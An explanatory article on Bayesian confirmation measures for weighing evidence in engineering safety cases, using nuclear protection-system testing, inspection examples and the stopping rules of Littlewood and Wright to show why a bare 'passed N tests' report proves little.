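# Confirmation measures in safety cases: would the same evidence appear if the claim were false?

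## Claims, arguments and evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system has some critical property, most often that it is safe or reliable enough to use. Engineers who also deal with security and other properties call it an assurance case. Confirmation measures are formulas for judging how strongly a piece of evidence in such a case supports a claim. They compare the probability of the evidence if the claim were true with its probability if the claim were false.

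A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when conditions inside it become dangerous. Suppose engineers run the system through simulated emergencies and report that it "passed N tests", and an analyst cites the report as evidence that the system is reliable. A reviewer then asks whether an unreliable system could have earned the same report. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) use almost exactly this example in *Assurance 2.0* and conclude that it could, because nearly any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way don't count.

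### Who writes a safety case and who checks it

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. These disasters led to recommendations that someone should have to argue explicitly that such systems are safe. The practice has since spread to railways, cars, aircraft, medical devices and defence.

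In the British nuclear industry, the organisation responsible for a site (the "dutyholder") writes and owns the safety case, and inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assess it. *Safety cases*, the guide ONR published for its inspectors in June 2026, says the case should primarily help the dutyholder run the plant safely, and should also allow independent review. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) presents the guide as part of an effort to return safety cases to practical use, rather than have them serve as paperwork for the regulator.

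Developers and evaluators use a safety case differently. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes how developers have to explore every aspect of the system and satisfy themselves that it is safe. Evaluators try to understand why the system should be safe, examine a few parts in depth, and decide whether to allow or recommend its use, without repeating all of the developers' work. They therefore rely a good deal on developers having already asked themselves awkward questions.

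### The tree of claims

The argument in a safety case is structured as a tree, with the most important claim at the top. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. ONR gives the example that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to radioactive release in normal operation and anticipated faults. Argument steps connect a broad claim to the narrower claims beneath it and give the reasons why the narrower claims together establish the broad one. The evidence at the bottom consists of test results, calculations, operating records and other observations or analyses.

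Hawkins builds a small tree for an insulin infusion pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. One argument step divides this into three claims, one for each hazard in the developers' log: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. The step holds only if the log is complete, and this log omits allergic reactions to the materials, which experience with earlier pumps has revealed. Hawkins therefore adds that hazard to the log and a fourth claim to the tree. The claim that the log lists every hazard needs its own evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby would call it a side-claim, an extra condition that must hold for an argument step to be valid.

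Researchers disagree about how strict the steps in a safety argument must be. Hawkins considers safety arguments mostly inductive, meaning that the lower claims make the upper claim probable but don't guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby want deductive steps wherever possible, so that the upper claim must be true if the lower claims and side-claims are true. They argue that an inductive step contains an unstated doubt, and that a developer who has to make the step deductive must state the doubt and look for evidence about it.

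### Where logic stops

Even when every step in a safety case's argument is deductive, the evidence beneath it comes from observing the world. If a system shuts down correctly in a test on Tuesday, it doesn't logically follow that it will do so on Wednesday. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat this part of the case as a matter of epistemology, the study of justified belief, and express the strength of a belief as a probability.

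They also recommend taking the step from evidence to claim in two stages. The evidence first supports a measured claim, which stays close to what the engineers recorded, such as "the system passed N tests". The measured claim then supports a useful claim about the system itself, such as "the system is reliable enough to protect the reactor".

The reliability required of a protection system is expressed as a probability of failure on demand (pfd), where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. Assessors of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used a target pfd of 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 10,000 demands on average. Supporting such a figure by classical statistics takes between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). Engineers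 typically generate these demands at random in a simulated environment.

The number of tests matters, but the tests must also follow the operational profile, meaning that engineers draw the inputs as they occur in use. A system that handles common, easy demands but fails on a rare type will look better than it is if the tests leave out that type. A test oracle, which might be a second program or an engineer with a specification, must also judge whether each result was correct. If the oracle records failures as successes, a bad system can have an excellent test record.

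### Bayes' rule

The probabilities in a safety case are usually subjective: each is a person's judgement, on a scale from 0 to 1, of how likely something is. The prior, P(C), is the probability of a claim C before the evidence E comes in. The posterior, P(C|E), is its probability afterwards. Likelihoods run in the other direction. P(E|C) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E|not-C) is the probability of the same evidence if the counterclaim, the negation of the claim, is true. Bayes' rule connects them:

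P(C|E) = P(E|C) × P(C) / [P(E|C) × P(C) + P(E|not-C) × P(not-C)]

In an invented example, a team inspects 100 software products, of which 80 are free of dangerous faults. It gives clean reports to 90% of the fault-free products and raises false alarms about the rest. It misses the faults in 30% of the faulty products and gives them clean reports too. That makes 72 clean reports for fault-free products and 6 for faulty ones. A clean report therefore raises the probability that a product is fault-free from a prior of 0.80 to a posterior of 72/78, or about 0.92.

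Now suppose the team is careless and also gives clean reports to 90% of the faulty products. There are now 72 + 18 = 90 clean reports, and 72/90 is 0.80, the same as the prior. P(E|C) is unchanged, because a fault-free product is as likely to get a clean report as before. But P(E|not-C) now equals P(E|C), so a clean report gives no support to the claim. A reviewer who checks only whether the posterior is high might still find 0.80 respectable, and would then credit the inspection with confidence that was already in the prior.

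Even when the goal is a posterior, there are reasons to ask people for likelihoods. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that people often find it easier to estimate how probable a concrete observation is, given some state of the world, than to estimate the reverse. Likelihoods also follow the direction of cause and effect, since the state of the software helps to produce the inspection result.

### Assurance 2.0 and its defeaters

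Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and assessing safety cases. It restricts developers to five kinds of argument step, one of which brings evidence into the argument, and the reasoning above the evidence steps should be deductive. Assessors consider how well each item of evidence distinguishes the claim from the counterclaim, and accept it only when its weight crosses some threshold. For most purposes, Bloomfield and Rushby accept ratings such as low, medium and high instead of numbers.

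Developers also search for reasons why the case might be wrong. They stop when they are confident that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. Some doubts will remain, and developers must examine them and accept them knowingly. Confidence therefore involves more than weighing evidence. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) assesses it through the logic of the argument, the probabilities, the history of challenges and replies, and the remaining risks.

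A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or an argument step. The term comes from the philosopher John Pollock, who distinguished undercutting defeaters from rebutting ones.

An undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence does not justify the claim, though the claim may still be true. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle that engineers have checked extensively against the previous version of a system. The checks seem to be fairly strong evidence that the oracle is sound, but if the requirements have since changed, the checks give no information about how the oracle handles the new ones.

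A rebutting defeater is evidence that contradicts a claim. In Hawkins's example, developers claim that a certain type of failure is impossible in their system, but there is a record of one such failure.

A reviewer who asks whether an unreliable system would also have passed the N tests is looking for an undercutting defeater. If an unreliable system would have passed, the test results give the analyst no good reason to call this system reliable, though it may still be reliable. A log of the system failing to shut the reactor down would instead count directly against the claim.

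Defeaters can be wrong too. In Hawkins's infusion pump example, one defeater is that users might modify the pump, so that the design document no longer describes it. The developers answer with tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof. Hawkins recommends keeping a record of such exchanges so that later readers can see that someone raised the problem and dealt with it. If a defeater is right, the developers have to change the argument or the system, or consciously accept the risk.

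### Confirmation bias

A method for asking about the counterclaim is useful because psychologists have found that people often don't ask about it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes or is currently considering. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) reviews many experiments on it, including a task that Peter Wason published in 1960. The experimenter shows participants three numbers, such as 2-4-6, and asks them to find the underlying rule by proposing their own triplets. People tend to guess "successive even numbers" and test only more successive even numbers. If the actual rule is "numbers increasing in size", the experimenter says yes to all of those triplets, and the participants never find out that their guess was wrong.

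A test report that almost any system could get has the same flaw. Nickerson says that people often consider how well an observation fits their hypothesis (P(E|C) in Bayes' rule) but neglect how well it would fit the alternative (P(E|not-C)).

Unlike Wason's participants, people who write safety cases usually have a stake in the answer, because their task is to build a case for a system that their own organisation wants to use or sell. They are at risk of both kinds of one-sidedness that Nickerson distinguishes. One is knowingly arguing for a position, as a lawyer does for a client. The other is favouring some evidence without realising it, which is what psychologists mean by confirmation bias.

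The standard cautionary example is the Royal Air Force's loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review, concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss. The actual one contained many errors and missed the key dangers. His list of common shortcomings, which ONR reprints for its inspectors, includes cases that set out to argue that an aircraft is safe without examining why it might not be. He called them "self-fulfilling prophesies". An author who starts by assuming the aircraft is safe has little reason to look for hazards the case has missed. Haddon-Cave also objected to the Nimrod case's outsourcing, its bulk and the absence of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft.

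Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, reject some criticisms of them as resting on false premises, but accept the risk of confirmation bias as credible. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

Outside reviewers help, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that they tend to become involved only periodically and mostly towards the end. Hawkins wants authors to challenge each layer of the argument as they write it. Using confirmation measures extends this challenge to each piece of evidence, because working one out in its likelihood form requires considering P(E|not-C). One study that Nickerson describes gives some reason to expect such prompting to work, since participants could give reasons against their own view when the experimenters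 explicitly asked for them. Still, giving a reason is easier than judging how probable a test report would be for a bad system.

### From codebreaking to safety cases

Comparing likelihoods to weigh evidence is older than the safety case. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good did it in their codebreaking work during the Second World War. Philosophers developed related measures to explain how observations support scientific hypotheses, a subject that became known as confirmation theory. John Maynard Keynes proposed one such measure in 1921, followed by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim in 1952, Rudolf Carnap in 1962 and Ellery Eells in 1982.

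Safety engineers began requiring an explicit argument in a safety case in the 1970s, and organising it around claims and evidence in the 1990s. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 manifesto recommended confirmation measures for weighing that evidence. They have since worked with the aerospace company Honeywell and others on a prototype tool, Clarissa. They say an assessor can use it to attach a confirmation measure to a piece of evidence and mark the step as accepted once the weight is high enough.

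## Formulas for the weight of evidence

A high posterior, P(C|E), doesn't show that the evidence E supports the claim C, because the prior may already have been high. The careless inspection team's clean report left the probability unchanged at 0.80, so it should get a weight of zero, as it does under every confirmation measure.

The careful team had a 0.9 probability of giving a clean report if the product was fault-free and a 0.3 probability if it was faulty. Its clean report raised the probability that the product was fault-free to 0.92 and deserves more weight. Every confirmation measure gives this report a positive number, but the numbers differ because the formulas compare different quantities.

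### Comparing the posterior with the prior

Eells's measure subtracts the prior from the posterior. Keynes's measure divides the posterior by the prior and takes the logarithm:

Eells(C,E) = P(C|E) − P(C)

Keynes(C,E) = log [P(C|E) / P(C)]

For the careful team, Eells's measure gives 0.12. The ratio in Keynes's measure is 1.15, and its logarithm is 0.21. All logarithms here are to base 2, and another base would change only the unit. The logarithm of 1 is zero and the logarithm of a ratio below 1 is negative, so evidence against a claim gets a negative weight.

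Bloomfield and Rushby credit the difference measure to Eells, while Atkinson's *Confirmation and justification. A commentary on Shogenji's measure* (2009) credits it to Carnap, who also proposed a different measure discussed below. *Comments and Criticism* (2000) calls the difference the most standard measure.

Eells's measure depends on how many percentage points a claim's probability gains, while Keynes's depends on the factor by which it rises, which favours claims that began as improbable. Suppose one claim rises from 0.001 to 0.1 and another from 0.5 to 0.9. Keynes's measure ranks the first far higher, because it has become 100 times as probable and the second less than twice as probable. Eells's measure ranks the second higher, because it gains 0.4 and the first only 0.099. *Towards a Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation* defends the ratio's ranking of a similar pair as arguably sound,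 because one probability there goes from "a ridiculously small value to a noticeable one".

The prior limits how high both measures can go. If a claim has a prior of 0.9, even evidence that proves it can raise its probability by only 0.1, or a factor of about 1.11. This matters in a safety case because competent engineers may have given good reason to believe a claim before the first test.

An assessor can also calculate Keynes's measure from likelihoods, since by Bayes' rule P(C|E)/P(C) equals P(E|C)/P(E). For the careful team, 0.9/0.78 is again 1.15. An assessor who estimates both ratios and gets different answers has judged inconsistently, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a software tool could flag this.

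The likelihood form also shows that evidence weighs most when P(E) is small, which means that the evidence would be surprising in general. The same holds for a second item of evidence, E₂, once assessors have accepted a first, E₁:

P(C|E₂ and E₁) / P(C|E₁) = P(E₂|C and E₁) / P(E₂|E₁)

After one batch of successful tests, a second successful batch is to be expected whether or not the claim is true, so the right-hand side is close to 1 and the second batch adds little. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers should look for evidence of a different kind, such as static analysis, which examines a program without running it.

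### Comparing the claim with the counterclaim

P(E) is an average over the cases where the claim is true and the cases where it is false. Good's measure compares the two cases directly:

Good(C,E) = log [P(E|C) / P(E|not-C)]

The ratio inside the logarithm is the likelihood ratio, L. For the careful team, L is 0.9/0.3 = 3, which gives a weight of 1.58 bits when the logarithm is to base 2. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) scores safety-case evidence this way. Many authors use "weight of evidence" only for Good's measure, but *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), an analysis of legal proof, warns that the term has acquired conflicting meanings.

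Good's measure also has a form that uses only the prior and posterior. It depends on odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. If 80 products are fault-free and 20 are faulty, the odds that a product is fault-free are 80/20, or 4. Bayes' rule applies to the claim and to the counterclaim:

P(C|E) = P(E|C) × P(C) / P(E)

P(not-C|E) = P(E|not-C) × P(not-C) / P(E)

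Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(E):

P(C|E) / P(not-C|E) = L × P(C) / P(not-C)

The posterior odds are therefore the prior odds multiplied by L. Good's measure is log [O(C|E) / O(C)], where O stands for odds. The careful team gave clean reports to 72 fault-free products and 6 faulty ones, so the posterior odds are 12, three times the prior odds of 4.

Suppose a second team, just as accurate and with unrelated errors, also gives the product a clean report. The odds rise from 12 to 36, and the probability from 0.92 to 0.97. Good's measure gives each report 1.58 bits, for a total of 3.17. Eells's measure gives 0.12 for the first report but only 0.05 for the second, and Keynes's gives 0.21 and then 0.08. The second report is as good as the first, and scores lower on these two measures only because the claim's probability had less room to rise.

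Weights add up like this only if the errors are unrelated. If the second team uses the same method and always repeats the first team's mistakes, its report is certain to match the first one, so L is 1 and the report adds nothing. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* recommends judging such dependent items together.

Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure uses the same two likelihoods but keeps the result between −1 and 1:

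KO(C,E) = [P(E|C) − P(E|not-C)] / [P(E|C) + P(E|not-C)]

The careful team scores 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007) note in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support* that dividing the top and bottom of the formula by P(E|not-C) turns it into (L − 1)/(L + 1). Both this expression and log L rise whenever L rises, so Good's measure and Kemeny and Oppenheim's always rank evidence in the same order. The gaps between their scores differ, though. Likelihood ratios of 100 and 10,000 become 6.6 and 13.3 bits on Good's scale, but 0.98 and 0.9998 on Kemeny and Oppenheim's.

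All of these measures agree on whether evidence supports a claim at all. *On the symmetry of evidential support* (2026) proves this with a two-by-two table. The careful team sorts the 100 products into 72 fault-free with clean reports, 8 fault-free with false alarms, 6 faulty with clean reports and 14 faulty with alarms. A clean report makes "fault-free" more probable exactly when 72 × 14 is greater than 8 × 6, which is also exactly when a fault-free product is more likely than a faulty one to get a clean report. A reviewer can therefore check either condition and get the same yes or no.

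### Ranking two improvements

Which of two items of evidence is stronger can depend on the measure. Suppose one item raises the probability of a claim from 0.9 to 0.99, and another raises the probability of a different claim from 0.1 to 0.5. The odds of the first claim rise elevenfold, from 9 to 99, and the odds of the second rise ninefold, from 1/9 to 1, so the first item is stronger by Good's measure. The second item is stronger by Eells's measure, because it adds 0.40 to the probability and the first adds only 0.09. It is also stronger by Keynes's measure, because it makes its claim 5 times as probable and the first makes its claim only 1.1 times as probable.

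A safety engineer has reason to prefer Good's measure here. In the first case, the probability that the claim is false fell from 0.1 to 0.01. If the claim is that a protection system works, the evidence has removed nine-tenths of the doubt about it. In the second case, the claim is still as likely to be false as true. Good's measure depends on the reduction in doubt as well as the increase in belief, so it can still show large differences near certainty.

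A weight describes what the evidence contributed. It doesn't show that the first claim is safe enough or that the second is less promising for further work. Somebody still has to decide whether the resulting probability is acceptable.

### Which measures are acceptable

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer measures that depend only on the prior and the posterior. A measure should rise when the posterior rises, and it should fall when the prior rises, because the evidence contributes less to the final probability of a claim that was already probable. The measures of Keynes, Eells, Good, and Kemeny and Oppenheim all meet these conditions.

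Carnap's measure doesn't. It compares how often the claim and the evidence occur together with how often they would do so if they had nothing to do with each other:

Carnap(C,E) = P(C and E) − P(C) × P(E)

For the careful team, Carnap's measure is 0.72 − 0.80 × 0.78, or 0.096. If the inspectors toss a coin after each inspection and add the result to the report, a "clean, heads" report is half as likely as a clean report, and the measure falls to 0.36 − 0.80 × 0.39, or 0.048. The weight halves even though the coin has no bearing on the software and the prior and posterior are unchanged. Atkinson makes the general argument that if a measure depends on P(E) in addition to the prior and posterior, anyone can change its value by adding an irrelevant detail to the evidence.

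The difference P(E|C) − P(E|not-C) has the same defect, since the coin reduces it from 0.6 to 0.3. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure is unchanged because the coin halves both its numerator and denominator.

The three conditions imply that if two items of evidence bear on the same claim with the same prior, every acceptable measure gives more weight to the one that produces the higher posterior. A reviewer who wants to know whether a code analysis or a batch of tests better supports a particular claim can therefore use any of these measures. Their rankings can differ only when the evidence bears on claims with different priors.

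### An oracle validated on the previous version

Bloomfield and Rushby apply these ideas to their example of a test oracle that engineers have validated only against the previous version of a system. The claim C is that the oracle is sound, and a reviewer of the validation results might well rate P(C|E) as high.

The reviewer should then ask how probable the good validation results would be if the oracle were unsound for the current version. If the requirements have changed a little, an oracle that misjudges the new ones could have performed perfectly on a version without them. P(E|C) and P(E|not-C) are then equal, so the numerator of Kemeny and Oppenheim's fraction is zero. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence has no value unless the engineers know more about the oracle's structure and about how separate the changed requirements are from the others.

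Zero is the right weight for the claim that the oracle handles the changed requirements. It is slightly too low for the claim that the oracle is sound for the whole current version, because the oracle must also handle the unchanged requirements, and the validation provides some evidence about those.

For example, suppose the prior probability that the oracle handles the unchanged requirements is 0.80, and that the validation would go well with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.3 if it doesn't. These are the careful inspection team's numbers, so the posterior is 0.92 and L is 3. Suppose also that the oracle has an independent 0.5 chance of handling the changed requirements, which the validation doesn't affect. The probability that the oracle handles both sets of requirements then rises only from 0.40 to 0.46.

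For the whole claim, L is 0.9/0.7, or 1.29. The probability of the evidence if the claim is false is as high as 0.7 because an oracle that is unsound for the current version may be wrong only on the changed requirements, in which case the old validation would still have gone well. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure drops from 0.5 for the unchanged requirements to 0.125 for the whole claim. Any number of further checks on the old version can't raise the probability of the whole claim above 0.5, so the engineers need to validate the oracle on the changed requirements.

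Keynes's measure would not reveal the problem. The ratio of posterior to prior is 0.92/0.80 for the unchanged requirements and 0.46/0.40 for the whole claim, both 1.15. Atkinson discusses this as the problem of irrelevant conjunction. If someone adds a statement to a claim and the evidence has no bearing on that statement, Keynes's measure gives the enlarged claim the same weight as the original. The measures of Eells, Good, and Kemeny and Oppenheim all give it less. Since safety cases often go wrong by claiming more than the evidence covers, this is a strong reason not to use Keynes's measure alone.

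### Shogenji's condition for combined claims

The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji added a condition for combining two claims that are independent of each other both before and after the evidence comes in. If each claim has a weight above some threshold, the claim that both are true should also have a weight above it, and likewise if each weight is below the threshold.

The earlier measures break this rule. Suppose that evidence raises the probability of each of two independent claims from 0.1 to 0.5, and so raises the probability of the combined claim from 0.01 to 0.25. With a threshold of 0.3 on Eells's measure, each claim passes with 0.40, but the combined claim fails with 0.24. Good's measure can give the opposite result. With a threshold likelihood ratio of 10, an assessor would reject each claim, which scores 9, but accept the combined claim, whose odds rise from 1/99 to 1/3, a factor of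 33.

Shogenji's own measure meets the condition:

Shogenji(C,E) = 1 − log P(C|E) / log P(C)

The quantity −log P(C) is how surprising it would be to learn that the claim is true, and the measure is the share of that surprise the evidence has removed. The measure is 0 when the evidence leaves the claim's probability unchanged and 1 when the evidence proves the claim. The careful team scores 0.64. In the two-claim example, each claim scores 0.70, and so does the combined claim.

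Atkinson proved that any measure meeting all four conditions must rank evidence the same way Shogenji's does. Take two independent claims that share a prior y and a posterior x. The combined claim has prior y² and posterior x², and one of the conditions requires it to have the same weight as each claim alone. The measure must therefore keep its value however many times we square both numbers. Squaring doubles both log x and log y, so their ratio stays the same, and Atkinson shows that a continuous measure can depend only on this ratio.

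The condition follows from Shogenji's argument in *The degree of epistemic justification and the conjunction fallacy* (2009) that people want to gain true beliefs as well as avoid false ones. An improbable claim usually contains more information, so accepting it can be worth a greater risk of error. Shogenji distinguishes this "justification" from confidence, which people need to calculate the expected results of a decision.

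Suppose a reactor's safety case rests on 100 independent claims, and the evidence has raised the probability of each from 0.9 to 0.99. Shogenji's measure gives 0.90 for each claim and 0.90 for all of them together, yet the probability that all 100 are true is only 0.37. Shogenji intended the measure to stay constant in this way, but it would be a poor guide to whether the plant is safe, because someone deciding whether to run the reactor needs confidence that the claims are true.

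Bloomfield and Rushby generally accept measures that fail the fourth condition, and they deal with combined claims by requiring adequate support for every part. Support for a combined claim doesn't automatically pass to the statements that follow from it. In one of their examples, learning that a card is an ace raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1/52 to 1/4, which is strong support on most measures. The ace of hearts is red, but the probability that the card is red stays at 1/2.

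### Is one measure correct?

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether one of these formulas is the right one. Fitelson pointed out in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation and the Problem of Measure Sensitivity* that a great many arguments in the field depend on the author's choice of measure, and that this dependence is often unstated. For example, anyone who argues that an irrelevant statement, like the one in the oracle example, weakens the support for a claim is relying on a measure other than Keynes's.

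Milne (1996) defended Keynes's measure as the "one true measure of confirmation" by listing five conditions that a measure should plausibly satisfy and showing that only Keynes's satisfies them all. The fifth is that evidence must support two claims equally if they make it equally probable. This condition leads to the trouble with the oracle. "Sound for the unchanged requirements" and "sound for all requirements" both make a good validation result 90% probable, so an assessor who accepts the condition must give the result the same weight as evidence for both.

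Huber (2008), in *Milne's Argument for the Log-Ratio Measure*, replaced P(E) with P(E|not-C) wherever Milne's conditions used P(E) as the point of comparison. The same style of proof then singles out Good's measure. Huber takes the two proofs to describe what each formula measures. Keynes's measures the change in a claim's probability, and Good's measures the change in its odds. Neither proof settles which change people should care about. Huber cites the philosopher James Joyce for the view that both relationships are important.

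Crupi and colleagues proposed a different test, that evidence proving a claim should always score higher than evidence that only makes a claim more probable. Learning that a die shows 2 proves that it shows at least 2, which raises the probability of that claim from 5/6 to 1. Learning only that the die shows 1 or 2 raises the probability that it shows 1 from 1/6 to 1/2. Eells's measure gives the proof 0.17 and the weaker inference 0.33, and Keynes's also ranks the proof lower. Kemeny and Oppenheim's gives the proof its maximum of 1 and the weaker inference 0.67. Of the eight existing measures that Crupi and colleagues compared, only Kemeny and Oppenheim's passed the test.

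They also proposed a new measure, Z, which passes too. For evidence in favour of a claim, it is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes:

Z(C,E) = [P(C|E) − P(C)] / [1 − P(C)]

For evidence against a claim, the divisor is P(C) instead. The careful team cut the doubt from 0.20 to 0.08, so Z is 0.62. Crupi and colleagues prefer Z to Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure partly because, when two statements count against each other, Z gives each the same weight against the other. They think this is how it should be for statements such as a report that a card is an ace and a report that it is a face card.

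Crupi and colleagues constructed four cases to show how far the measures can diverge. The eight existing measures they considered rank these cases in eight different orders. The table gives the values of five measures, including Shogenji's and Z, for the four cases.

| Rise in probability | Eells | Keynes | Good | Shogenji | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.32 | 0.30 | 4.00 | 4.53 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
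| 0.15 to 0.48 | 0.33 | 1.68 | 2.39 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 to 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 4.39 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Keynes's measure and Z rank the four cases in opposite orders. Good's measure gives the first and last cases similar scores, higher than the other two, because the odds rise more than twentyfold in both.

Statisticians still disagree on this. Evans and Zheng (2026), in *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief*, count data as evidence for a claim whenever the posterior exceeds the prior, as Keynes's measure does. But they judge the strength of that evidence by the posterior rather than by the size of the change. On this view, evidence that moves a claim from 0.980 to 0.981 is strong, since it raises the claim's probability and leaves it very high. For a safety case this brings back the original problem, because the probability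 was already 0.980 before the evidence was considered.

Bloomfield and Rushby respond to this dispute by arguing that safety assessors usually look for strong evidence, on which the measures are likely to agree. This is largely true. For example, with a prior of 0.5 and a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the posterior is 0.999, and the measures of Eells, Keynes, Shogenji, and Kemeny and Oppenheim all come within 1% of their maximum for that prior.

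Assessors can easily miss the agreement if they look only at the raw numbers. With a prior of 0.9 and the same likelihood ratio of 1,000, Eells's measure gives just under 0.10. That is lower than the 0.12 for a single careful inspection with a prior of 0.80 and a likelihood ratio of only 3. On Good's measure, the first item scores 10 bits and the inspection scores 1.58 bits. Assessors who use Eells's or Keynes's measure therefore have to read each score alongside the prior.

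## Why a test that ignores failures passes almost any system

Bloomfield and Rushby object that a report containing only the statement that a protection system "passed N tests" is no evidence of reliability. The likelihoods support this objection and show what a report must contain to provide some evidence.

If a system has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001 and its failures are independent of each other, the probability that it gets through 4,603 demands without failing is 0.999⁴⁶⁰³, or just under 0.01. A worse system has an even smaller chance. Engineers therefore say that such a run shows the pfd to be below 0.001 "with 99% confidence". In classical statistics, this means that a system with a pfd of 0.001 or higher would pass the test less than 1% of the time. It doesn't mean that the claim has a 99% probability of being true.

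### Counting only the passes

If the engineers keep presenting demands until they have 4,603 passes, and leave the failures out of their report, a system with a pfd of p needs 4,603/(1 − p) demands on average. A system with a pfd of 0.0001 will usually finish in 4,603 or 4,604 demands. One that fails half the time needs about 9,206, and one that fails 99 times in 100 needs about 460,000. Even 460,000 demands may be practical on a fast simulator.

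Unless the system fails on every demand (a pfd of 1), it will eventually record 4,603 passes with probability 1. So P(E|C) and P(E|not-C) are both 1. Good's measure is then log(1/1) = 0, and Kemeny and Oppenheim's is (1 − 1)/(1 + 1) = 0. Raising N to a million would make the test take longer, but both measures would still be zero.

Limiting the total number of demands helps very little. If the engineers must stop after 10,000 demands, the limit rules out only systems that fail more than about 54% of the time, which could be rejected without a test.

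Now suppose the engineers report that they presented exactly 4,603 demands and saw no failures. For a system that fails half the time, the probability of this is 0.5⁴⁶⁰³, which is below 10⁻¹³⁸⁵. The number of passes is the same as before, so all the weight of the evidence comes from knowing that there were no failures.

### Restarting the count

Requiring N passes in a row improves the test, but it is still too weak if the engineers may restart the count after a failure and report only the successful run.

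Let q be the probability of passing one demand, and let W(N) be the average number of demands needed to reach a run of N passes. The system must first complete a run of N − 1, which takes W(N − 1) demands on average, and then face one more. If it passes, the run is complete. If it fails, which has probability 1 − q, the whole wait starts again:

W(N) = W(N − 1) + 1 + (1 − q) × W(N)

Rearranging gives W(N) = [W(N − 1) + 1]/q. Since W(0) is zero, W(N) is the sum 1/q + 1/q² + … + 1/qᴺ, which equals

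W(N) = (1/qᴺ − 1) / (1 − q)

With a fair coin, for example, three heads in a row take 14 tosses on average.

For a system with a pfd of 0.001, the average wait for N = 4,603 passes in a row is about 99,000 demands. The system needs about 100 attempts, but most end early. For a pfd of 0.002 the average wait is about 5 million demands, and for a system that fails half the time it is more than 10¹³⁸⁵. Requiring the passes in succession therefore excludes terrible systems, but it doesn't reliably exclude systems only somewhat worse than the target. Those are the most important for a reliability test to catch, because developers have usually noticed the terrible ones already.

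Allowing restarts greatly reduces the weight of evidence a pass provides that a system has a pfd of 0.0001 rather than 0.001. (The counterclaim actually covers a range of pfds, and an assessor would have to average over them.) If the engineers get a single attempt, the better system passes with probability 0.63 and the worse one with probability 0.01. The likelihood ratio is 63, or 6 bits on Good's measure. If they may restart as often as they like within 100,000 demands, the better system is practically certain to produce a run of 4,603 demands without failure, and the worse one does so with probability 0.64. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.6, or 0.65 bits.

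Bloomfield and Rushby therefore change the claim to "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures". The last four words rule out any failures before the run, including those in earlier test campaigns. To confirm this, an analyst needs a log of every demand, not just a list of passes.

### Allowing failures but counting them

A test that allows no failures can reject good systems. A system with a pfd of 0.0001, ten times better than the target of 0.001, still has a 37% chance of failing at least once in 4,603 demands.

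Engineers can allow some failures if they count them and run a longer test. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) gives the total test lengths needed for the same 99% bound. The table adds the probability that each of the two systems passes.

| Failures allowed | Demands | Passes if pfd is 0.001 | Passes if pfd is 0.0001 | Likelihood ratio |
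|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,603 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 63 |
| 1 | 6,636 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 86 |
| 2 | 8,403 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 95 |

The worse system has the same 1% chance of passing under each plan, while the better system's chance is higher under plans that allow failures. Allowing failures therefore makes a pass slightly stronger evidence, but it requires more testing.

If a test allows one failure in 6,636 demands, the engineers should report how many failures they saw, not only that the system passed. The likelihood ratio is 394 if they saw none and 39 if they saw exactly one. If they report only "at most one failure", it is 86 in both cases.

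### How long should the next test be?

Littlewood and Wright's paper grew out of a case involving the software in a nuclear reactor's primary protection system. The regulator licensed the software on qualitative arguments, but the utility volunteered to show statistically that its probability of failure on demand was no more than 0.001. The utility planned to do this by running 5,000 simulated demands without a failure.

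The parties also discussed what to do if the system failed. The regulator would insist that the developers remove the fault, and would then give credit only for failure-free demands after the repair. One proposal was to treat the repaired system as new and repeat the same test. This discards the failure along with the earlier passes, so it is less cautious than it looks. Littlewood and Wright point out that a system given a 4,603-demand test over and over will eventually pass even if nobody ever fixes anything.

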